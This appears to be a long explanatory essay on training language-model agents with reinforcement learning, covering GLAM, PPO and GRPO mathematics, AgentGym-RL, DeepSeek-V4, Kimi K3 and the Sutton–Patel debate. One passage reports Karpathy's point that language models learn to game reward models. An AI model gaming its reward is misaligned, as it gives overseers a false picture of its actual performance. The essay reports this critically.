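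RL seems to have contributed something that imitation did not. On the simplest task, walking to an object, GLAM's model succeeded 82% of the time after 400,000 steps of practice. Training on the same number of moves by a flawless scripted player gave a success rate of 73%, though the difference is close to the margin of error. Carta and colleagues also cite an earlier result from ScienceWorld, a text environment of science tasks, where language models trained to copy expert play did worse than a far smaller network trained from scratch by RL.

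The team then altered the environment and tested the trained model without further training. Unfamiliar object names made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered success by 13%. Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered success by 87%. With everything in French, the model succeeded at the walking task 2% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent choosing at random. On a new combination of familiar tasks, picking up one object and then another, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 7% before RL training and 5% for random choice.

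So the model had learned something general about rooms and objects, but its behavior was tied to the exact wording of its commands. The CALM team had worried about this kind of overfitting. In *Language models in RL*, a Hugging Face course text, Clément Romac, one of GLAM's lead authors, calls this line of work "still very preliminary" because it needs every observation as text and a great deal of computing power. GLAM's model also learned quickly from its prior alone, without writing any thoughts, so its success doesn't test the step that Yao considers decisive in his argument.

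### The infinite empty boxes

Counting thoughts as actions should make learning harder, which Yao illustrates with a puzzle. An agent choosing at random between two boxes, one holding $1 million and the other empty, can expect to win $500,000. If there are also infinitely many other empty boxes, it can expect to win nothing. Thoughts are like those empty boxes because there are infinitely many of them and none earns a reward directly.

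Yao answers that the agent has seen such boxes all its life, in all kinds of games, and that opening them prepares it to choose the right one. He apologizes for not fully making sense of this. His answer combines two claims, which a finite version of the puzzle helps separate.

Suppose there are 998 extra empty boxes. A single random choice is worth $1,000. But a thought doesn't end the game, so let the agent open up to 100 boxes and stop when it opens one of the original two. It then has an 18% chance of reaching an original box in time, and its expected winnings rise to about $91,000. That is still far below $500,000, and it still shrinks towards zero as the number of empty boxes grows. In general,

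expected winnings = p × q × $1,000,000

where p is the probability that the agent gets around to acting at all and q is the probability that it then picks the right box. Without thoughts, p is 1 and q is 0.5. Thinking pays only if it raises q by more than it lowers p. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.8, for instance, the agent can expect $760,000.

Pretraining can plausibly keep p high, because a language model gives almost all strings of words a negligible probability, which effectively rules out most of the empty boxes. But thinking can't raise q in the puzzle as Yao states it, because nothing distinguishes the two original boxes and thinking adds no new observation. Thinking helps only when the agent has an unused clue, such as having passed a blue key on the way to a blue chest. The explanation therefore works for situations that resemble what people have written about, but it gives little reason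 to expect the same benefit in an environment whose rules are unlike anything in the training text.

Carta and colleagues in effect ran a small test of the first claim. They trained agents to walk to an object with three, six or nine available commands, only three of which were useful. The set of nine included "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". The extra commands did not slow GLAM's pretrained model, but its rivals learned less efficiently. However, the test had at most six useless commands, not infinitely many, and choosing "think" did nothing, so the model had no way to write a thought. The experiment therefore provides evidence about p but not about q. The natural evidence about q is ReAct, though critics dispute how much its written reasoning contributed.

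### What people forecast, and when

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Wired in 2023 that people could think of the company's then-forthcoming model, Gemini, as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the world's best Go players. According to The Decoder's report on the interview, *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, the techniques in question are reinforcement learning and tree search, which systematically looks ahead through possible moves.

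Gemini did not yet have planning when it launched at the end of that year. Asked in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* whether it could power agents that make reservations, Hassabis said that DeepMind was thinking hard about it and that people should "watch this space". The systems on Yao's list match about half of the original description, since his recipe includes reinforcement learning but no tree search. Hassabis has not given up on tree search. In a later interview published by CMSWire, he said he was very interested in hybrid systems and gave AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and tree search as an example.

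While Google was still training Gemini, a participant in an online discussion predicted that the line between language models and short-term planning agents would disappear within 6 to 12 months. The participant argued that observations, actions and rewards are just more tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts, so developers could record agents at work and add the records to the training data. The participant conceded that an algorithm such as PPO might learn a given task better, but thought that knowledge from all the other text could make up for it. Most of this training would not be reinforcement learning in Byrnes's narrow sense. Outsiders can't check the part of the forecast about systems for internal use at Google, but for public systems the predicted date was too early.

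Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, expected "foundation agents" to transform machine decision-making as language models had transformed work with text. They proposed three stages:

- Collect or generate huge amounts of interaction data, from internet videos, robots and simulators.
- Pretrain a model on these trajectories without rewards, for example by having it predict the next action.
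- Align the result with language models, which would add knowledge of the world and human values.

Liu and colleagues tested their plan only on a small scale, pretraining a model on five simulated movement tasks and five Atari games and then tuning it on one new task and one new game. They also saw that the plan would be hard to carry out, because any language task can be turned into producing text, but controlling a robot arm and controlling a power grid share no such common format. Yao's recipe nearly reverses the order, starting with language and adding action afterwards. It avoids much of the format problem by concentrating on tasks that a computer can already present as text or screen images.

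In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain at production scale. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy attributes this to a lack of genuine rewards. A game of Go has a winner, but a summary, a joke or an answer to a slightly ambiguous question about installing software is hard to score objectively. Developers instead used reward models trained to predict what people tend to like, which Karpathy called a "vibe check", and a language model soon learns to game them. The same problem had already appeared in WebGPT in 2021.

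Yao's list of successes appeared eight months later, so Karpathy's remark quickly went out of date as a description of the field. Karpathy's reason for it has held up better. Yao's three components treat reward as part of the environment, which works for a game that supplies one, but the essay doesn't explain what replaces it when the task is creative writing. Yao comes close to the issue when he argues that deciding what to train AI systems to do, and how to measure it, will now matter more than inventing methods. A team that defines a good measure of success for a new kind of work has also done much of what is needed to define a reward.

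### Merged in training, not yet in use

Yao's case shows that the two kinds of agent now share a training method. WebGPT showed in 2021 that rewards could change the weights of a language model that acts over many steps, GLAM showed that this could work far better than RL from scratch, and the systems Yao names brought the approach into widely used products. It is less certain how far the resulting skills generalize. Yao writes that a method invented for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next o-series model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. His numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and they don't separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining. GLAM tested the same model on an unfamiliar task before and after RL and found a gain of only a few percentage points.

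Yao points out that learning in use remains an open problem. He writes that a software engineer at Google gets better at fixing problems in the company's code as she gets to know it, whereas a coding agent can fix many problems in the same repository without becoming more familiar with it. He partly blames testing. A typical benchmark gives an agent 500 separate tasks and averages the results, so the agent gets no credit for memory it builds up from one task to the next. Methods for long-term memory exist, but researchers lack the benchmarks that would show the need for them.

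The essay's evidence that one design works across domains is also weaker than its opening list suggests. Everything on the list happens on a computer. The robotic hands in his history come from the earlier period of RL without language priors, and he names no robot trained by the new method. He also doesn't compare his general systems with specialists that had similar information and training. GLAM's model did beat specialist RL agents, but in a single simulated room, and it was hundreds of times larger than one of them.

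The case for shared training doesn't depend on combining the two kinds of agent. Of the systems in Yao's history, CALM is the best example of such a combination, and he presents it as the attempt whose limits led him to look for something else.

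## How reinforcement learning trains a language agent

Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at repairing software. The developer has a stock of tasks, each consisting of a code repository with a known fault and a set of tests that pass only when the fault is gone. One step of training with reinforcement learning (RL) then goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, say a calendar that rejects 29 February, and opens eight copies of the repository. Each copy sits in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside.
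2. The same model attempts the repair in all eight, using the ordinary agent loop of thoughts, tool calls and tool outputs. The attempts differ because the program draws each token at random from the probabilities the model gives.
3. When an attempt ends, a verifier runs the tests and sets the outcome reward, which is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
4. The program turns each reward into an advantage, a number that is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse.
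5. It changes the model's weights so that the tokens the model wrote in the better attempts become more probable and those it wrote in the worse attempts become less probable. It leaves out every token that came from a tool.
6. It discards the attempts and starts again with new tasks and the updated model.

Real training runs do this for many tasks at once. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training small models to plan trips, with eight attempts per task and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The models first learned to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories from a stronger model. They then trained with RL on 1,000 new tasks, going through the set five times, for a total of about 40,000 attempts. The verifier used a language model to convert each written plan into structured data and a program to check that data against the constraints.

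### The policy gradient

Training tries to maximise the expected reward of a trajectory τ when a model with weights θ does the acting:

J(θ) = E[r(τ)], with τ drawn from the policy π_θ

In pretraining, a developer can calculate directly how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error. That doesn't work here, because a test suite returns a bare number, with no information about how the number depends on the weights. The policy-gradient method gets around this by working with the probabilities of the actions:

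∇J(θ) = E[r(τ) × Σₖ ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ)]

The term ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action aₖ more probable in situation sₖ. The formula adds up these directions for all the actions in an attempt, multiplies the sum by the attempt's reward and averages over attempts. The training program then moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction.

The same mathematics explains why tool outputs don't contribute to the gradient. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities that the model writes each thought or command and the probabilities that the environment responds as it does. Only the model's probabilities depend on its weights, so the environment's add nothing to the gradient. But a transcript combines commands and responses in a single stream of tokens, so the training program has to identify the responses and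 mask them, which excludes them from the gradient. Nathan Lambert says in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture for his course on post-training, that the model must not learn to predict the external system. Without the mask, a successful repair would also train the model to write lines such as "all tests passed", which only the test program should produce. The masked tokens still affect what the model does next because they stay in its context.

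With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula makes the actions in successful attempts more probable, while failed attempts add nothing to the update. The update is correct on average, but any single one depends heavily on which attempts happened to succeed. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, reduces this noise by replacing r(τ) with r(τ) − b, where b is a baseline. Subtracting b doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, which makes the terms containing b average to zero.

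Suppose a verifier gives 10 for success and 9 for failure. Without a baseline, the program would strongly reinforce whatever it sampled, and the one-point difference would show only over very many attempts. With a baseline of 9.5, it reinforces successes and discourages failures from the start. PPO and GRPO, the best-known methods for language models, differ mainly in how they get this baseline.

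### PPO and GRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind GLAM, learns its baseline. A second network, the critic, estimates the value V(sₜ) of each situation, and the advantage is the reward minus this estimate:

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. Attempts are expensive to collect, so the program often makes several updates from the same batch, and after the first update the model is no longer the one that produced the attempts. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

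min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the two limits. Let ε be 0.2, and take a token from a good attempt that originally had a probability of 0.30. Raising its probability to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain, so the push stops there. For a token from a bad attempt, the push stops once the probability has fallen to 0.24. The minimum in the formula deals with updates that have gone the wrong way. If the token from the good attempt has dropped to 0.15, the unclipped term is the smaller one and the push back up stays fully in force.

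The critic is typically as large as the policy itself, which makes PPO expensive for big models. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight calendar repairs pass their tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of successes.

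| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, whereas for a model that succeeds half the time, all eight attempts will have the same result in less than 1% of groups.

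Developers therefore need tasks that the model can do sometimes but not always. The trip-planning researchers mixed easy, medium and hard tasks in a ratio of 4:3:3. Lambert warns that developers can easily generate tasks that are trivial or far too hard.

GRPO also does little for credit assignment, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not that token helped. Pointless steps should be about as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, so their effects roughly cancel over many attempts, although longer attempts mean that more of them are needed.

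GRPO trains only a policy and no critic, so the language agent lacks the value function that SayCan's robot and many classic RL agents had. The method itself does not train the model to estimate its chances of success.

### One answer or many turns

Developers first used RL to improve a language model's single answers, which is the one-step case in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The prompt is the only state and the complete answer is the only action, so the reward is r(a) and there are no later rewards to discount. In the many-turn case, the model receives an observation oₜ = O(sₜ) at each step, and its actions can change the underlying state, sometimes with some randomness.

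The calendar repair is a one-step task if the developer pastes the faulty file into the prompt and asks for a corrected one, and a many-turn task if the agent has to find the fault in the repository. In the many-turn task, attempts in which the agent opens the right file succeed more often, so training makes the agent more likely to open it, even though doing so doesn't fix anything by itself. RL over many turns can therefore teach an agent to gather information, which one-step training can't reward.

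"One-step" is a slightly misleading name, because a language model writes one token at a time. A 2,000-token answer can count as one action or as 2,000, one per token. The plain policy gradient is the same either way, since the log probability of the answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Unlike in multi-step training, nothing new comes in from outside while the model writes its answer. Each new state is just the previous text with one more token added.

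A language agent's action can be a token, a turn or a tool call. Xi and colleagues treat each turn as one action, made up of a stretch of reasoning and the command that follows it. Zhang and colleagues count tool calls as actions separate from free text, and a single tool call can contain a sequence of smaller actions.

The choice matters once a method clips its updates or divides credit. Suppose an update makes each of the 200 tokens in a turn 1% more probable. Each token stays well within a 20% clipping limit, but the whole turn becomes 7.3 times as probable. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, computes and clips a single ratio for the whole sequence. GiGPO, another method in the survey, estimates advantages for individual turns, which could let a useful search receive credit even if the attempt later failed.

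### AgentGym-RL

WebGPT and the trip planner both learned by imitation before they learned from reward. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small open models could learn to act from RL alone. Its software separates the environment, the agent and the training algorithm, so researchers can swap any one of them. Each environment runs as a service that accepts a few standard requests, such as to report the current observation, carry out an action or reset.

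The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five environments:

- WebArena contains working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum.
- The deep-search environment asks questions that require several rounds of searching.
- TextCraft is a text game in which the player combines materials into objects.
- BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions.
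- SciWorld is a text simulator of science experiments.

The researchers found that, on deep search, a model limited to ten turns per attempt improved quickly and then collapsed into repetitive, unproductive actions. With a limit of five turns, training was stable but performance levelled off. Their remedy, ScalingInter-RL, raises the limit in stages, for example from five turns to eight and then to ten. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model at different stages with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

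| Environment | Before RL | After RL | After RL with staged turn limits | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| Deep search | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% | 49.5% |
| TextCraft | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

On BabyAI, the model with staged limits scored 96.7% and o3 scored 94.4%. The largest gain was on SciWorld, where RL raised the score from 1.5% to 50.5%. Xi and colleagues suggest that RL works best in simulated worlds with clear rules and direct cause and effect, where an agent can easily find a successful path by exploring. Real websites and noisy search results have less clear rules and less direct cause and effect.

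Ordinary RL accounts for most of the improvement in the table, and the staged limits add between 2 and 4 percentage points. The exact schedule made little difference. In a later version of *AgentGym-RL*, seven schedules for deep search all scored between 36.8% and 39.1%, compared with 34.0% for RL without a schedule.

The choice of algorithm mattered more than model size. With GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++ in all three environments where the team compared them. When the smaller model was trained with REINFORCE++, it scored 13.3% on deep search, no better than before training. REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards across a batch of different tasks, so success on an easy task can earn as much credit as success on a hard one. GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

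The paper's claim that its agents match or surpass commercial models needs some qualification. It reports that they averaged higher than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 stayed ahead in all three environments in the table. Some of the tests were also small. The trained agents' WebArena percentages correspond to 50 tasks, so using staged limits there gained two tasks. The paper describes the agent as showing "unique robustness at maximum complexity" on the hardest level of TextCraft, but its score of 33% appears to be one success in three tasks. The overall average also differs between versions of the paper, at 58.6% in one and 61.8% in the other.

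The results are still good evidence for shared training. Rewards from multi-turn tasks changed the model's weights, and performance rose a lot while the agent kept the same ReAct format. They are weaker evidence for a general agent, because the reward curves run for different numbers of steps in each environment, which suggests that the team trained a separate copy of the model for each.

Training made the model less likely to get stuck repeating itself, a familiar weakness of frozen language agents. The untrained model repeatedly clicked on parts of a web page that did nothing, much as ReAct's agent repeated its earlier thoughts, while the trained model more often backed out and tried something else. The trained model still made other mistakes, such as recalling a fact in one science task when it should have run the experiment. On some websites it reached the right page but then wasted steps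 clicking and scrolling. On SciWorld, the trained model did better with two attempts than any comparison model did with 64, which bears on the dispute over whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

### From R1 to agents in products

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, started the current wave of interest in GRPO. R1 was a reasoning model trained on single answers that a rule-based program could check, so it showed the algorithm's power but not its use in training an agent over many turns. Agent products followed within months. Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, among the commercial systems that routinely rely on tool use shaped by RL.

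Chinese developers have published more of their methods. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the company Moonshot, describes a joint RL stage that trains the model in real and synthetic environments. Its successor, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), adds joint RL on text and images.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate process. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Each specialist starts by imitating good examples and then goes through RL with GRPO. In DeepSeek's previous model, a further round of RL on a mixture of tasks came next. For V4, the company replaced that round entirely with on-policy distillation, which trains one student model to match more than ten specialists:

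L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is a specialist, wᵢ is its weight, and the KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. The student writes its own attempt. At each token, the specialist gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. This provides far more information than RL, which gives one score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

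The distillation stage isn't reinforcement learning in Byrnes's narrow sense, because the specialist provides a target for every token. Much of the final model's skill comes from reward only indirectly, through learning from specialists trained with RL. This makes the label "RL agent" harder to apply to the finished system, though in practice it is no less a product of RL.

NVIDIA took a similar route with its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Lambert quotes the company as explaining that, as the number of environments grows, each area contributes only a few samples to a batch, which dilutes its learning signal. He also reproduces figures showing what each stage added.

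| Benchmark | After imitation | After RL on mixed tasks | After distillation | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |

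The developer measured a gain of 27 points in customer service from RL on mixed tasks, but only about 2 in software repair, where the model was already fairly strong after imitation. These results show that RL made a substantial difference to a large agent model on several kinds of task, though the size of the gain varied widely.

### Rewards for work that tests can't score

A test suite can't check whether a report is well argued, which is the problem Karpathy raised in 2024. The usual solution has been a reward model trained on human judgments, as in WebGPT. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a "generative reward model", which reasons in writing about an attempt using a rubric. The same network attempts the tasks and judges the attempts, and RL trains it to do both.

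DeepSeek reports that this gives highly robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations. I would treat the claim of robustness with some caution, because a network that misses a certain kind of mistake in its own writing may well miss it when judging too. RL would then reinforce attempts that contain the mistake.

Rewards also control how long a model thinks. DeepSeek trained V4's reasoning modes with different penalties for length. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the larger V4 model scored 59.1% in the mode without extended reasoning and 67.9% in the mode that allowed the most reasoning. Some of that difference comes from the extra computation when the model is used, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of RL alone.

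### Environments take most of the effort

Yao suggested that once a model has good priors, the RL algorithm might be the most trivial part. Moonshot's latest technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), fits this view. It presents a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and names RL as a highlight of its post-training. According to Lambert, the report has one sentence on the RL algorithm, which Moonshot reused from K2.5, and about seven pages on environments and sandboxes. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training. Some contained imitations of Gmail, Notion and Slack, where a single attempt at a task could involve thousands of tool calls.

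Running so many sandboxes is a large engineering problem. DeepSeek's system manages hundreds of thousands at once. A sandbox may be idle up to 98% of the time while the model produces its next command, so Moonshot built sandboxes that it can pause. Saving one takes 133 milliseconds.

Interruptions can distort training. DeepSeek's computing cluster may stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. If the chance of an interruption were 1% in any minute, a 10-minute attempt would have a 90% chance of finishing undisturbed, but a 100-minute attempt would have only a 37% chance. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would make short attempts overrepresented among the completed ones, and the model would learn to write less. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this bias by saving each token as the model produces it and resuming from the same point.

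Smaller groups face the same costs on a smaller scale. TMax, an open project to which Lambert contributed, generated about 14,600 environments for command-line agents. The tasks ranged from single commands to workflows of 30 to 60 steps. A standard training run used eight machines for two to three days, six to generate attempts and two to update the weights. The sandboxes for one run of a 9-billion-parameter model cost about another $3,150. The resulting model solved 27.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best result for an open model of its size at the time.

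In Moonshot's K3 results, which Lambert shows, scores rose with the amount of computation used for RL across eight areas of agent work. The average number of steps per attempt also rose, because the model learned from rewards to keep working for longer without being prompted to.

### Learning the task or learning the scaffold

RL can adapt a model to the scaffold used in training. Moonshot warns that training with a single scaffold can cause overfitting, so it trained K3 with several, including its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA used at least two scaffolds for every type of task. GLAM had a related weakness, and its success rate fell sharply when the researchers replaced its commands with synonyms.

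An NVIDIA experiment called Polar, which Lambert also describes, shows how large this effect can be. The researchers trained the same model on the same tasks with the same algorithm, but in different scaffolds. In Codex, an unfamiliar scaffold, RL raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 3.8% to 26.4%. In Qwen Code, which the model already used fluently, the score rose only from 34.6% to 35.2%. Even after training, the model scored lower in Codex than it had in Qwen Code before training. Most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex therefore probably came from learning to use the scaffold, with little improvement in repairing software.

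## The case for agents that learn from experience instead of text

Moonshot, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all start with a model trained on text, then add reinforcement learning (RL). Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL, thinks text is the wrong place to start. His former student David Silver, a central figure in DeepMind's AlphaGo, has founded a company to build an agent with no pretraining on human data. If they are right, training language models with rewards is a detour, and the best agents will eventually be a more ambitious kind of RL agent than the old game-players.

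### Streams, actions, rewards and plans

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people but probably can't surpass them that way in the fields that matter most. Developers are running out of good text, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has thought of yet. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

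They expect such agents to differ from ordinary language models in four ways. First, an agent's experience would be a single stream lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot's conversations are short and little carries over from one to the next. For example, a health assistant connected to a user's watch could track their sleep and diet for months, and recommend something that brings no benefit this week if it predicts one by the end of the year.

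It would also act on and observe the world directly. It might operate a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory, whereas a chatbot only exchanges text with a person. Silver and Sutton saw this change beginning in models that run code and in early agents that use a computer through its ordinary screen and controls.

Rewards would be grounded, meaning that they measure what an action led to. If an expert scores cake recipes only by reading them, the agent learns to write recipes that look good to experts, and it can't discover a good one that they underrate. If a user bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, even though it comes from a person. Heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels could serve as rewards, but none covers everything a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level scheme. A neural network turns a request such as "improve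 my fitness" into a reward built from measured signals, and the network is gradually adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. They admit that this doesn't guarantee a perfect match with what people want.

Finally, the agent would plan by using a world model to predict the effects of its actions. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict the effect on the user's heart rate. Silver and Sutton worry that an agent that reasons only the way people write will inherit people's mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

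A coding agent trained by RL in sandboxes already has some of this. It acts on real files, and its reward depends on a consequence of its actions, whether the tests pass. A model that grades reports against a rubric is more like the expert reading the recipe. The coding agent mostly lacks the stream, because each training attempt starts afresh. Silver and Sutton allow that such systems could develop into theirs. They write that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation", and suggest that a language model could choose actions or simulate their consequences inside a planner.

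### Sutton's argument about priors and goals

Sutton took a harder line five months later. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, put to him a position close to Yao's, that imitation gives a model a useful prior for learning from experience. Sutton rejected this. His argument runs as follows:

1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about something, so there has to be a truth for it to be about.
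2. An agent can only use such a belief if it has some way to check it in the course of normal life. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward. For a prediction, the agent waits and sees what happens.
3. A model trained on text learns what a person said in a given situation. Nothing in that setup makes one reply right and another wrong.
4. What the model has learned is therefore not a prior about what to do.

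Patel objected that a model predicts the next token and the text then confirms or refutes the prediction. Sutton answered that the next token is the action the model should take, not the world's response to that action. Patel also pointed out that you can ask a model how a user will reply. Sutton accepted that it would answer, but said the model would not be surprised if the user responded differently, and would not change as a result.

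Sutton also likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting text as a goal because it changes nothing in the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

These arguments apply well to a model that has only been pretrained, but less well once a developer adds rewards, as Patel noted when he mentioned the models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that such a system can have a goal, which is to find the proof. But he said mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. Software falls between the two, because a repository follows rules but an agent often finds out what a command does only by running it.

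The first step of the argument also sets too strict a requirement for a prior. Beliefs learned from text can help an agent find the reward just by making the rewarded actions more probable, even if the beliefs didn't come from the reward. In the chest game, random typing had a 1 in 1.28 billion chance of producing the solution on the first try. If a model that has read about keys and locks gives each of the seven correct commands a probability of one half, its chance is 1 in 128. The reward then provides the ground truth that the text didn't. GLAM's pretrained model had this kind of advantage.

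A prior learned from text can also hurt an agent. Suppose a chest opens only after three knocks in a row. An agent that picks at random from 20 commands has a 1 in 8,000 chance of knocking three times in a row. If a model's training text makes knocking on a chest seem unlikely, and the model gives each knock a probability of 1 in 1,000, its chance is one in a billion. Silver and Sutton have this kind of case in mind when they call for exploration that finds behavior "radically different from human priors". Text can therefore help or hurt, and arguing about the meaning of "prior" can't settle which it will do in a given environment.

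### Is imitation a kind of trial and error?

Patel replied that the two ways of learning are continuous. Early in training, a language model often predicts a different token from the one in the text, much as a child tries to say a word and gets it wrong. He called this "very short-horizon RL" and asked why a model trained this way couldn't be the starting point for learning on the job. Many people who expect most future computation to go into learning from experience still expect the agent to begin as a language model.

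A little mathematics shows how far the comparison holds. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. Pretraining moves the weights in the direction ∇log p. Now suppose that the model draws a token at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, so the policy gradient is

∇p = p × ∇log p

For any one token, imitation and reinforcement learning push the weights in the same direction, but the push from RL is, on average, only p times as strong, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. If p is 1 in 10,000, the push is 10,000 times weaker, because the model would almost never produce that token on its own. Pretraining is fast because the text supplies the right token even when the model is very unlikely to produce it. Patel is right that the two are related, and Sutton's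 response identifies the difference, which is that in pretraining the model learns from "something that will never be available during its normal life."

They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn a lot by copying. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders and make small adjustments. Sutton agreed with that account but considered such learning a small addition to trial and error, which people share with squirrels. He argued that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to follow.

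In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, Sutton makes the point better. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Khurram Javed, another former student of Sutton's, adds that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. This is a strong argument about bodies, and it suggests why robots need practice of their own. It has little force against a coding agent, because the agent's actions are text and it can exactly copy a command that a person typed.

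### What Go can settle

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero, its successor, started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. It became the stronger player and also mastered chess.

Both sides can cite AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo started from imitation and still beat the best human players, so starting that way doesn't limit an agent to human level. AlphaZero did better without imitation. When Patel brought up the two systems to show that a superhuman agent can still improve, Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it used no human knowledge. Patel had already mentioned that the architecture changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

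Go is also unusually easy for a beginner to learn from. Even two players who move at random will finish a game with a winner, so the worst agent still gets a useful reward from every game. By contrast, random commands in a broken repository almost never make the tests pass. A computer can also simulate millions of games of Go exactly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that RL agents of that period didn't make the leap from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. AlphaZero shows that an agent can do without human examples when practice is easy to simulate and every attempt is informative, but it is weak evidence about cases where most attempts get no reward.

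Sutton also has a more general, historical reason for distrusting human knowledge. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on what people know. He regards language models as an example of both, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite stock of human text. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later need not be a mistake in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into relying on human knowledge. He called that explanation speculation, and later in the conversation he said that a pattern from 70 years of research needn't hold for the next 70.

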